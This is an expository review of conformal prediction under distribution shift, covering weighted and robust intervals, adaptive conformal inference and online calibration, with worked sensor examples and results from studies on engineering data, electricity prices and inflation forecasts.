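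Suppose someone shuffles the 20 hours, so we don't know which one is from winter. Without a shift, each hour would have a 1/20 probability of being the winter one. With the shift, a humid hour is six times as likely as a dry one to be the winter hour, because 3/0.5 = 6. The weights restore coverage because they assign these probabilities to the 20 errors, so the winter error has at least a 90% probability of falling at or below the weighted 90% quantile.

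Weighting also has a cost, because a few heavy examples determine the cutoff. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give a cutoff of about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example it is 19.5²/39.75, or about 9.6, so weighting discards roughly half of the information in the 19 hours.

In practice, users have to estimate the density ratio, which they can do by training a classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. This requires no outcomes for the new inputs, but the exact coverage guarantee no longer holds.

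Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, using a linear model with five inputs. They resampled the test data to create a known shift. At a nominal 90%, coverage was 82.2% for unweighted intervals, 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. Coverage varied more across random splits with exact weights than for ordinary intervals without a shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller. This was a favourable case, because every test input came from the same range as the calibration inputs.

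### An audit of weighted intervals

Lawal and colleagues tested weighted CQR on their seven engineering datasets at a nominal level of 95%, using trees as the base model and a classifier to estimate the weights. In the table, "infinite" is the share of test points with an infinite interval, and coverage is calculated on the remaining points.

| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample size | Infinite | Coverage | Hard shift: effective sample size | Infinite | Coverage |
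|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Coverage of the finite intervals is near 95% in most cases. But under hard shift an average of 85% of the intervals are infinite, and 98% are on the five datasets that require extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues consider infinite intervals the right response to extrapolation, since the calibration data contain no information about errors in the new region.

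On the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals for about eight test points per run, and these covered only 67% of the outcomes. This can happen even when the theory applies, because an infinite interval counts as covering the outcome. If 85% of intervals are infinite, the finite ones need to cover only 67% of their outcomes for overall coverage to reach 95%.

Lawal and colleagues created the soft shift in six datasets themselves, so they knew the exact density ratio and could test whether badly estimated weights caused the infinite intervals. With exact weights, 28% of the intervals were infinite, compared with 26% with estimated weights. Better estimates would therefore not have helped, and the cause must be the small effective sample. Even with equal weights, a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration errors. On the yacht data, the effective sample size was only 19 on the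 random split, where 31% of the intervals were already infinite.

On the same six datasets, unweighted CQR covered 91% of outcomes under soft shift and 83% in the worst subgroup. Weighted CQR covered 95% and 92%. This comparison somewhat favours weighted CQR because its figures exclude points with infinite intervals, which are probably among the harder ones.

Lawal and colleagues recommend monitoring the effective sample size, but this doesn't detect every problem. On the naval data under hard shift, the effective sample size was 86, yet every interval was infinite. It measures how evenly weight is spread across the calibration examples and doesn't include the weight of the new input, which can be enormous.

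*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead chooses weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new inputs as closely as possible, with no weight above a set maximum. A second version also drops new inputs that have no counterpart in the calibration data. In tests that predicted classes of molecules rather than numbers, the methods reduced the gap between actual and nominal coverage by more than half compared with existing ones.

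They also proved a bound on this gap. One term in the bound is at least 5 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so at an effective sample size of 100 it is at least 50 percentage points. The bound explains why small samples are a problem, but it is too loose to be useful for samples of the size in the table.

### Why input weights can't correct a conditional shift

The weights depend only on the inputs, so they can change how much each summer error counts but not the errors themselves. If the winter air is full of wood smoke, the method gives more weight to cool, humid summer hours. But the errors in those hours came from summer dust, so reweighting them cannot show how far off the sensor is in smoke. If the inputs have the same distribution as in summer, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

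Weighted CQR covered 97% of the points with finite intervals on the turbofan dataset and 95% on the air-sensor dataset, although both datasets contain conditional shifts. The method does not guarantee such coverage under a conditional shift, as the earlier example of two winters with the same inputs shows. The infinite intervals on these datasets came only from inputs that had become more common.

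### Widening intervals for a stated worst case

Robust conformal methods have the user state how large a change the intervals should withstand, instead of estimating the shift. They then find the smallest cutoff that keeps coverage at the nominal level for every change up to that size. Because the limit applies to the errors, it covers both covariate and conditional shifts. Cauchois and colleagues developed the first such method, for changes measured by f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions. They showed that the worst-case cutoff is an ordinary quantile of the old errors at a higher level.

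The simplest rule calibrates at 1 − α + r instead of 1 − α, where r is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) includes this rule in a method for planning safely in changed environments. As in the method of Ai and Ren, a 90% interval becomes infinite when r reaches 0.1.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow every error to move by up to ε and a share ρ of the errors to take any value. The worst-case cutoff is the (1 − α + ρ) quantile plus ε.

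Suppose the summer errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5, so the ordinary 90% interval is ± 8.2. The engineers want to allow for ε = 2 and ρ = 0.05. The 95% quantile of the error size is 9.8, and adding ε gives a robust interval of ± 11.8, which is 44% wider. The ordinary interval's coverage could fall as low as 74%.

The type of change matters as well as its size. In the earlier example of a smoky winter, every concentration rose by 15. The engineers could allow for this with ε = 15, which gives an interval of ± 23.2. They couldn't allow for it with total variation, because the distance between the summer and winter error sizes is 0.81, above the limit of 0.1. If a few sensors fail completely and the rest work as before, a small ρ is enough, but ε would have to be as large as the worst failure.

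*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers only the first kind of change, in which every value can move by a limited amount. It derives the same correction, adding that limit to the cutoff, for both conformal prediction and a method from robust optimization.

These guarantees hold only if the real change stays within the stated limits. If the engineers choose ± 11.8 and the smoky winter arrives, the interval covers 26% of outcomes. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible amount of shift from existing data, but they describe it as heuristic. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classification, so their experiments don't show how wide a regression network's intervals would have to be under a real shift. The city could best choose ε and ρ from reference readings from an earlier winter.

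## Can calibration with new outcomes restore coverage?

Once true outcomes arrive from the new conditions, a calibration method can count how many fall outside their intervals and adjust the widths. In most of the tests below, this brought average coverage to within about two percentage points of the nominal level. But the method adjusts only after the intervals have missed some outcomes, so coverage is low just after a change. The intervals can also become very wide or even infinite, and the method needs a steady supply of true outcomes.

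### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miss rate α fixed but calibrate each interval at a working level αₜ, which changes over time:

1. Form the conformal interval at level 1 − αₜ. At the start, αₜ usually equals α.
2. Observe the outcome. Set errₜ to 1 if it lies outside the interval and to 0 otherwise.
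3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a step size that the user chooses.

For a 90% target, each outcome outside the interval lowers αₜ by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval, and each outcome inside raises αₜ by 0.1γ, which narrows it slightly. αₜ therefore has no net change when one outcome in ten falls outside.

Return to the case in which the standard deviation of the sensor's errors doubles in winter, here from 5 to 10. The engineers have a large summer calibration set and choose γ = 0.02. The first winter hours might go like this:

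| Hour | αₜ | Interval | Size of error | Result | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ± 8.2 | 11 | miss | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.082 | ± 8.7 | 4 | hit | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.084 | ± 8.6 | 13 | miss | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.066 | ± 9.2 | 9 | hit | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.068 | ± 9.1 | 17 | miss | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.050 | ± 9.8 | 2 | hit | 0.052 |

The original interval of ± 8.2 would have missed the outcome in hour 4. But 90% coverage in winter requires ± 16.4, and only 0.1% of summer errors are that large, so αₜ has to fall to 0.001. αₜ takes about 20 hours on average to reach 0.01, where the intervals are ± 12.9 and cover 80% of winter outcomes. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, reaching 0.01 takes about 85 hours.

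αₜ can also fall below zero. If it is 0.001, a single miss takes it to −0.017. The target coverage, 1 − αₜ, is then above 100%, so the method outputs infinite intervals, nine in a row, until hits have raised αₜ above zero. With a small calibration set, intervals become infinite while αₜ is still positive. If the engineers had only the 19 summer hours from the earlier example, every interval with αₜ below 0.05 would be infinite.

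Adding winter errors to the calibration set reduces this problem because αₜ then doesn't have to change as much. Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the model and recalculating the error quantiles on recent data, and using αₜ to correct the remaining coverage error.

### The long-run guarantee

The update rule guarantees a miss rate close to α in the long run, whatever the data do. The proof has two steps.

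First, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When αₜ is below zero, the interval is infinite and always contains the outcome, so αₜ rises. It can therefore only drop below zero from a value of zero or more, and one miss lowers it by less than γ, so it stays above −γ. The upper bound follows in the same way, because an αₜ above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses, so αₜ falls.

Second, add up the updates. If the intervals miss M times in T steps, then

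αₜ after T steps = α₁ + γ(αT − M).

Rearranging gives

M/T − α = (α₁ − αₜ after T steps) / (γT).

Since αₜ lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181/T, which is about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000.

The bound of 18 percentage points applies to overcoverage, and the bound on undercoverage is tighter. In the worst case for undercoverage, αₜ ends at −γ, and the number of misses beyond the expected 10% is (α₁ + γ)/γ = 21. Coverage is then at least 87.9% over 1,000 hours, but it could be as low as 69% over 100 hours and 72.5% over ten years of monthly data.

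The same count applies from any later moment, with the current αₜ in place of α₁. If αₜ had risen to 0.3 during a calm autumn, then after winter arrived the intervals could miss 61 more outcomes than expected.

A larger γ tightens the bound. With γ = 0.02 and αₜ at 0.1, there can be at most 6 excess misses, but every miss causes a bigger jump in width. Gibbs and Candès derive a good choice of γ for a simplified model in which the environment switches at random between states. It is about the square root of twice the average change per step in the ideal αₜ, so if the ideal level moves by 0.0001 per hour, γ should be about 0.014. But users don't know the ideal level. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, a practical choice that kept αₜ fairly stable while still following the shifts in their data.

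### What the guarantee leaves open

The coverage guarantee concerns only the number of misses. It allows 95% coverage in summer and 85% in winter, or good coverage in dry hours and poor coverage in humid ones. It also puts no limit on width, so a useless rule that outputs an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time still has exactly 90% coverage.

Gibbs and Candès therefore also measured local coverage, in moving windows of 500 trading days, for forecasts of stock volatility. They refitted a standard financial model on the previous 1,250 days and divided each error by the volatility that the model predicted. With αₜ fixed at 0.1, coverage was far from 90% for some stocks, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined. They present detailed results for four, chosen because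 the fixed version clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method's local coverage varied no more than chance would explain.

The adaptive method's local coverage varied much more when the errors were not divided by predicted volatility, even though the long-run guarantee is the same. Division had made the error distribution nearly constant, so αₜ needed little adjustment. A network with a useful variance output, or an ensemble whose spread grows with its errors, could help in the same way.

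They also used CQR to predict vote totals in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering the counties by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. With fixed calibration, coverage fell at each change of time zone, while with adaptive calibration it stayed near 90% throughout.

### Other ways to use new outcomes

The simplest alternative is a rolling calibration window, which keeps the target at 90% but computes the cutoff from only the most recent errors, for example the latest 200. In the sensor example, after 100 winter hours, half the errors in the window are still from summer, so the cutoff is 13.1 and winter coverage is 81%. Coverage reaches 90% once the last summer error has left the window. A shorter window adapts faster, but its cutoff is noisier because it depends on fewer errors.

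EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals, also refreshes its errors but needs no separate initial calibration set. As Stocker and colleagues describe it, the user trains perhaps 25 models, each on its own random resample of the data. For each training example, EnbPI averages only the models that did not train on it and records the error of that average. These errors set the first interval widths. As outcomes arrive, the new prediction errors replace the oldest ones. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a survey, contrasts this fixed-length window with the continuous adjustment of αₜ in adaptive conformal inference. EnbPI's guarantee is only approximate, and it assumes a stable distribution with dependence that fades over time.

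At any one time, EnbPI gives every input an interval of the same width. Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) instead trains a second model, a quantile random forest, to predict the quantiles of the next error from the current inputs. The width can then change for a humid hour before its outcome is known. But the forest is itself a form of quantile regression, so it can be wrong about conditions it hasn't seen.

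Other methods address the choice of step size γ by running several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different values of γ and averaging them, with more weight on the copies that have recently done well. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies this idea to stock volatility and to COVID-19 case counts in US counties. A "strongly adaptive" version combines copies that run over different stretches of time to respond to recent changes. According to Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, this version requires the user to know the maximum range of the predictions in advance, which is often impossible. Their own method has no step size, and its coverage bound holds as long as the errors grow no faster than some power of time.

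Conformal PID control borrows from the controllers that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. Its first part adjusts the half-width q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

With η = 1 µg/m³, a miss adds 0.9 to the half-width and a hit subtracts 0.1. Widening the interval from ± 8.2 to ± 16.4 then takes about 8 excess misses, compared with about 20 for adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 and summer errors. But η has the units of the outcome, so a value that suits one sensor may be far too small for another. The second part adds up all past excess misses and widens the intervals further if undercoverage persists. The third forecasts the next error from patterns such as the day of the week, so it can widen an interval before an hour when a large error is expected.

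When feedback records only whether each outcome fell inside the interval, the interval shrinks after every hit until an outcome falls outside, and then widens abruptly. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (Du, Luo and Aickelin, 2026) describes this pattern and proposes a method that also uses the distance between the error and the current cutoff, and damps the response with a quantile of recent errors. The method gave shorter intervals than earlier methods in most of the paper's tests. In the worst case, however, its long-run coverage can stay off target by a constant amount, which can't happen with adaptive conformal inference.

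### Recovery after a simulated jump

Stocker and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated series, using 300 values each for training, calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 50 runs. On three series with a stable distribution, all methods but one covered close to 90%. The exception was a method that reorders blocks of two or three neighbouring errors instead of single errors. EnbPI had the widest intervals.

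In a fourth series, the mean rose at the first test value by one standard deviation of the noise. Coverage fell to about 84% for split conformal prediction and 81% for a weighted method that used only the last 50 calibration errors. Coverage stayed at or near 90% for adaptive conformal inference and EnbPI.

The 81% coverage isn't evidence against rolling windows, because the method that produced it used 50 errors from before the jump and never replaced them. Coverage also fell less than the shift suggests. A bias of one standard deviation should reduce it to 74%, while coverage of 84% fits a bias of about 0.6 standard deviations. The forecaster's coefficients were fixed, but its inputs were recent values of the series, so its predictions probably followed the jump part of the way.

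Two of the successes are hard to explain. Methods that gave exponentially or linearly more weight to later calibration errors covered about 90%, although all their errors also came from before the jump. Adaptive conformal inference covered about 90% at all three step sizes, including γ = 0.001. With a bias of 0.6, its update rule implies average coverage over 300 steps of about 88% at γ = 0.01, but only about 85% at γ = 0.001, because αₜ would barely have moved.

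The simulations in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) tested larger shifts and also support the general result. When the relation between inputs and outcome changed, split conformal prediction covered 42% of outcomes, a rolling window 84% and adaptive conformal inference 90%. After an abrupt break, coverage was 52%, 89% and 90%, respectively.

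### Electricity prices

In *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024) used feedback from new outcomes to raise coverage from about 74% to the nominal 80%. They forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices in Germany and six Italian zones with ensembles of four networks, which they retrained every day.

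The table gives coverage in per cent at three stages, for networks that output quantiles and networks that output a normal distribution. The first stage is the raw ensemble. The second adds CQR, with separate corrections for each hour of the day and each end of the interval, based on the previous 182 days. The third adds the first two parts of conformal PID control.

| Market | Quantile, raw | Quantile, conformal | Quantile, feedback | Normal, raw | Normal, conformal | Normal, feedback |
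|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 75 | 78 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 81 |
| Northern Italy | 73 | 77 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 81 |
| Central-northern Italy | 75 | 77 | 78 | 85 | 82 | 81 |
| Central-southern Italy | 75 | 77 | 78 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Southern Italy | 74 | 76 | 78 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Sardinia | 71 | 75 | 78 | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| Sicily | 75 | 77 | 78 | 70 | 75 | 79 |

The 74% coverage that others cite is for a third kind of network, which outputs a skewed distribution. In Germany, conformal calibration raised this network's coverage from 74% to 77%, and adding feedback raised it to 80%, so feedback accounts for only half of the gain.

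For the normal networks, raw coverage averages 81% over the seven markets, close to the target, but it is 70% in Sicily and 85% in central-northern Italy. With feedback, coverage is between 79% and 81% in every market. The same feedback settings therefore corrected intervals that were too wide as well as ones that were too narrow.

Better coverage did not worsen the Winkler score. For the quantile networks in Germany, the score fell from 17.71 to 17.50 with conformal calibration and to 17.45 with feedback. But the networks were never more than a day out of date, so this experiment is weak evidence about models that go much longer without retraining. Brusaferri and colleagues attribute the narrow quantile intervals to overfitting as well as to changes in the data, and the comparison can't separate the two.

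Intervals with correct average coverage can also have low coverage in the most expensive hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested a recurrent quantile network on a full year of British prices. Its 90% intervals covered only 12% of prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. Conformal recalibration brought average coverage to the nominal level, but raised coverage of these spikes only to 19%, because it made the same correction regardless of market conditions. Averaging the network's quantiles with those of a quantile forest and a linear benchmark raised spike coverage to 65% without widening the intervals on average. Selecting hours by their actual price lowers coverage for any forecaster, but that can't explain the gap between 19% and 65%, because both figures are for the same hours.

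### The inflation surge of 2021–23

Oancea also compared seven calibration methods on 48 real series: monthly inflation in the 27 EU countries and the euro area, 13 US economic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Every method used the same boosted-tree forecaster, which Oancea trained once and did not update. The nominal level was 90%.

| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest series | Series below 85% | Average width rank (1 = narrowest) |
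|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78% | 52% | 30 | 2.1 |
| Rolling window | 84% | 66% | 24 | 3.4 |
| Conformal PID | 83% | 66% | 25 | 3.9 |
| Strongly adaptive | 87% | 75% | 20 | 3.5 |
| Several step sizes | 88% | 81% | 12 | 3.9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 88% | 80% | 12 | 5.5 |
| Regime-aware | 89% | 81% | 10 | 5.6 |

Adaptive conformal inference recovered most of the coverage that split conformal prediction lost. Running several step sizes at once gave almost the same coverage with narrower intervals. However, the 28 inflation series all went through the same surge, so they are much weaker evidence than 28 independent tests.

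Conformal PID covered between 90% and 91% in all seven of Oancea's simulated scenarios, but its coverage fell below 80% on 20 of the 48 real series. Its settings may not have suited series with such different scales, or the monthly series may have been too short for the feedback to take effect.

Oancea's own regime-aware method gives more weight to past errors that are recent or that came from similar inputs or a similar economic regime, and it also adjusts αₜ by feedback. In principle, the weights can widen an interval as soon as the inputs look unusual, before any miss. Oancea shows this for Germany and Romania, where the method widened its intervals early in the surge, while the method with several step sizes reacted late and lost coverage.

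Across all 48 series, though, feedback mattered more than weighting. Removing feedback raised the average gap between actual and nominal coverage from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Removing the recency weights raised it to 3.6, and removing the weights for similar regimes left it at 2.6. The two countries illustrate how early widening can work, but they don't show that it usually does.

The choice of method also depends on whether the user cares more about the Winkler score or coverage. The strongly adaptive method had the best Winkler score on 32 of the 48 series, but it covered less than 85% of outcomes on 20 of the 48. A central bank that publishes 90% intervals might prefer wider ones that keep their stated coverage. When Oancea replaced the trees with a neural network, the regime-aware method covered 91% of outcomes and the strongly adaptive method covered 88%, but the strongly adaptive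 method again had better scores.

### When outcomes arrive late

A twelve-month forecast made in January can't be checked until the following January. By then the forecaster has issued eleven more intervals without knowing whether the first one contained the outcome. Oancea repeated the comparison for longer horizons and gave the methods each outcome only when a real forecaster would have seen it.

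| Steps ahead | Several step sizes | Strongly adaptive | Regime-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| 6 | 84% | 80% | 87% |
| 12 | 82% | 79% | 84% |

At twelve steps, split conformal prediction and the rolling window had the best Winkler scores of the seven methods. Corrections based on year-old misses can come after conditions have changed again, so they may widen intervals that are already wide enough. The results at this horizon don't include coverage for these two simpler methods, so their better scores don't show that their coverage was closer to 90%.

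The regime-aware method also returned infinite intervals at long horizons, for up to 17% of predictions on one series. Its weights left too few relevant errors to support a finite interval. Oancea excluded these cases from the average scores, which makes the method look somewhat better than it was.

Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem, which the city could easily face. If the reference measurements come from filters that a laboratory weighs once a month, the sensor will produce about 720 hourly prediction intervals before the first correction. Each filter also gives only an average over many hours. An automatic instrument would provide a measurement every hour, but only for the sensor beside it. Using that sensor's αₜ for fifty others assumes that winter changes all their errors in the same way.

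## Are calibrated and uncalibrated methods compared fairly?

Many published comparisons are unfair because the calibrated method also uses newer data than the uncalibrated one, or a different prediction model, so the results don't isolate the effect of calibration. Studies that compare the same network's intervals with and without calibration show this effect more clearly. Calibration usually corrects average coverage, but whether the intervals widen for the inputs where they were too narrow depends largely on the network.

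### Who sees the new outcomes?

Suppose the city tests the summer ensemble over the winter in two versions. One keeps its weights and interval formula unchanged, and the other adds an online conformal correction that receives a reference reading every hour. If the corrected version's intervals cover 90% of the readings and the unchanged version's cover 60%, the difference may be due to the conformal method, or to the 2,000 winter readings, which might have helped any method that received them.

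Two controls would separate these explanations. The engineers could retrain the network on the winter readings as they arrive, without any conformal step. They could also apply the same online correction to the quantile, dropout and ensemble intervals to see whether the choice of neural method still matters when all three use feedback.

Brusaferri and colleagues retrained their electricity price ensembles every day, so their study controls for the effect of retraining. Feedback improved the coverage of the quantile networks beyond what daily retraining achieved.

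Agrawal and O'Sullivan refitted their recurrent quantile network every seven days, on the previous 728 days of British prices. They compared its raw intervals with two conformal versions. One used a fixed correction from the second half of 2024, and the other recalculated the correction every day from the latest 60 days. The network's training data and the errors for the daily correction ended two days before delivery. As an input, the network also received the prices for the day before delivery, which were already known. Calibration corrected average coverage but didn't improve the Winkler score. (They rest their conclusion on the daily version, because they had also used the second half of 2024 to choose the network's settings.)

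For ensembles, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies an online correction directly to the raw interval. The raw and corrected intervals come from the same ensemble members, so they differ only in whether they use feedback from past outcomes. For a five-day forecast, that feedback arrives five days later, as it would in real use.

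Schweizer and colleagues come closest to the control that applies one correction to all three neural methods. They calibrated each method on a rolling window of recent errors, using the same data and rule. But they report only calibrated intervals for real data, so those results can't show how much coverage the correction recovered.

None of these studies compares training the same network once with retraining it repeatedly, each with and without an online correction, so it is unclear how often one would have to retrain before the correction made no difference. Related research is little help. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) notes that almost all research on forecast stability, meaning how much forecasts change from one update to the next, concerns single-number predictions, not intervals.

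Methods can also differ in the inputs they use. In the engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, no method receives outcomes from the new conditions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But weighted CQR receives the new inputs, which it needs to estimate its weights, and the other methods don't.

### Is the predictor the same?

Split conformal prediction covered 48% of outcomes under hard shift in that benchmark, while the uncalibrated dropout network covered 65%. Lawal and colleagues built split conformal prediction on boosted trees, so the comparison is mostly between trees and networks and doesn't show that calibration lowers coverage.

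One can roughly estimate how calibration on old data would have changed the networks' coverage. Dropout already covered 96% on the random split, at a nominal 95%, so calibration there would hardly have changed its intervals or its coverage of about 65% under hard shift. The quantile network covered 90% on the random split. If errors are normal, its intervals needed to be 1.19 times as wide to reach 95%, which would raise its coverage under hard shift from 46% to about 53%. The datasets differ too much for this to be more than an illustration, but it suggests a gain of a few points at most.

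Every method should also get the same total number of outcomes, whether it uses them for training or calibration. Lawal and colleagues trained the models for their conformal methods on 80% of the training rows and kept 20% for calibration, while the other methods trained on all the rows. On the yacht data, this left about 123 rows for training instead of 154. Having fewer rows for training is a real disadvantage of calibration, so the comparison should include it.

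When raw and calibrated intervals come from the same predictor and the data distribution doesn't change, calibration achieves the coverage guaranteed in theory. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (Nava, Johny and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and calibrated dropout intervals on random splits of five datasets, at a nominal coverage of 80%. The raw intervals were quantiles of the dropout outputs, without a noise term.

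| Dataset | Raw dropout | Calibrated dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67% | 81% |
| Computing kernels | 53% | 77% |
| Superconductors | 45% | 80% |
| Blog comments | 50% | 80% |
| News popularity | 68% | 81% |

Their calibration step leaves the dropout outputs unchanged and only chooses more extreme quantiles of them, until the interval covers 80% of the calibration outcomes. The interval therefore can't extend beyond the smallest and largest outputs, and if the network's passes nearly agree, even that full range may be too narrow. Multiplying the spread by a learned factor can widen the interval without this limit.

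*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) compares raw and calibrated intervals from the same ensembles, which predict how simulated physical fields change over time. On three of the systems, calibrated 90% intervals covered 90% to 92% of the true values, and the Winkler score improved in all but one case, where it stayed the same.

### The same calibration on different networks

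Schweizer and colleagues' results show how much the network matters when the calibration rule is fixed. Their most relevant dataset contains daily pedestrian counts, and its test data include the COVID-19 period. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for one network architecture, averaged over 22 series. "Constant width" intervals use only the size of recent errors. "Scaled" intervals multiply a calibrated factor by the network's own spread at each input.

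| Source of the spread | Constant width | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 84% | 88% |
| Deep ensemble | 84% | 90% |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 84% | 91% |
| Quantile network | 83% | 82% |

With a constant width, all four methods undercovered by about the same amount. Scaling helped dropout and the ensembles, so their spread must have grown on some of the days with large errors. Scaling didn't help the quantile network, which has no term for uncertainty about the function.

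In an artificial test, the calibration was frozen as well. The networks were trained on a clean sine wave, and two new waves appeared in the test period. All the uncalibrated intervals undercovered. Calibrating on the original wave restored coverage for dropout when the interval used the spread of the dropout predictions, but failed for the quantile network with every scoring rule tested. This was an extreme test on a single series, so it doesn't show that dropout would do better under other shifts.

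Using a network's spread to set the width of calibrated intervals can also make them worse. On weekly series from a forecasting competition, constant-width intervals around one dropout network covered 90%. Scaling them by the dropout spread lowered coverage to 75% and nearly doubled the score, where lower is better. On solar power data, the quantile network's spread was informative. Calibrated intervals covered about 90% with or without the network's quantiles, but using the quantiles reduced the score from 0.60 to 0.36.

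### A wrapper against the forecaster's own quantiles

Many pretrained forecasters output quantiles directly. Users can take their intervals from these quantiles, or discard them and build a conformal interval around the point forecast. *RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) compared the two options for several strong forecasters. Its conformal method finds past errors that the forecaster made after recent histories similar to the current one, and takes their weighted quantiles. It also uses adaptive conformal inference to adjust its target level as outcomes arrive.

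The table shows results for nominal 80% intervals one step ahead. Each cell gives the Winkler score divided by the standard deviation of the target, followed by coverage. The "adaptive" column uses plain adaptive conformal inference around the same point forecasts.

| Forecaster | Datasets | Own quantiles | Adaptive | RareCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 10 | 0.59, 80% | 0.69, 80% | 0.61, 80% |
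| TimesFM-2.5 | 10 | 0.66, 83% | 0.73, 80% | 0.62, 80% |
| TabPFN-TS | 10 | 0.66, 78% | 0.77, 80% | 0.63, 79% |
| TiRex | 22 | 0.83, 80% | 1.06, 80% | 1.01, 75% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 22 | 0.88, 83% | 1.04, 79% | 1.00, 75% |
| TabPFN-TS | 22 | 0.86, 76% | 1.09, 79% | 1.13, 72% |

On ten datasets, RareCP beat the forecasters' own quantiles for two of the three forecasters and narrowly lost for the third. On the full set of 22, which includes those ten, the forecasters' own quantiles were clearly better.

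Heurich and colleagues tuned RareCP on earlier data from ten of the datasets and kept those settings for the other 12. With TiRex as the forecaster, the averages imply scores on those 12 of about 1.34 for RareCP, with 71% coverage, and 1.03 for TiRex's own quantiles. Tuning RareCP on these datasets might narrow the gap. Still, RareCP had more information than the forecasters, because it learned from a stretch of each series before the test and then from each new outcome. The forecasters' weights stayed fixed, and they received new outcomes only as part of the 64 recent values in their input.

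The comparison does not include an online correction of the forecasters' own quantiles. TimesFM-2.5 covered 83%, slightly too much, and TabPFN-TS covered 76% to 78%. A small correction could fix both coverage errors without discarding the information in the quantiles.

### Width only means something at equal coverage

Interval widths should be compared alongside coverage, because a narrow interval may miss too many outcomes. KOWCPI, one of the conformal methods in the same comparison, gave the narrowest intervals throughout. For TimesFM-2.5 on the 22 datasets, its average width was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for ordinary split conformal prediction. But it covered only 58% of outcomes, compared with 77% for split conformal prediction, and its Winkler score was worse, at 1.37 against 1.08.

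The opposite error is harder to notice, because the intervals still pass a test that only checks whether coverage reaches its target. Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators*, calibrate dropout intervals for networks that reconstruct physical fields. Conformal calibration already gives the correct multiplier for the dropout spread, but their published formula multiplies it by a further 1.96. If the errors are normal, the resulting "95%" interval covers 99.99% of outcomes and is almost twice as wide as it needs to be.

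Dewolf and colleagues excluded models that clearly undercovered and ranked the rest by average width. Their study is also a useful early example of treating calibrated and uncalibrated methods equally. It used random splits of ten datasets and tested each neural method in three versions: trained on half of the data, trained on all of it, and trained on half and calibrated on the other half.

The calibrated versions often gave the best intervals, because most raw ones covered too little or too much. But when a raw method's coverage was already close to 90%, its intervals tended to be narrower than those of its calibrated version, because it had trained on twice as much data. Changing the training/calibration split from 50/50 to 75/25 made the calibrated intervals 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. Some apparent disadvantages of calibration therefore come from setting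 aside too much data for it.

On two datasets with extreme outliers, the deep ensemble and a dropout network with a variance output had average widths about a hundred times larger than those of the other methods. A few enormous intervals can produce such an average, so the median width is worth reporting too.

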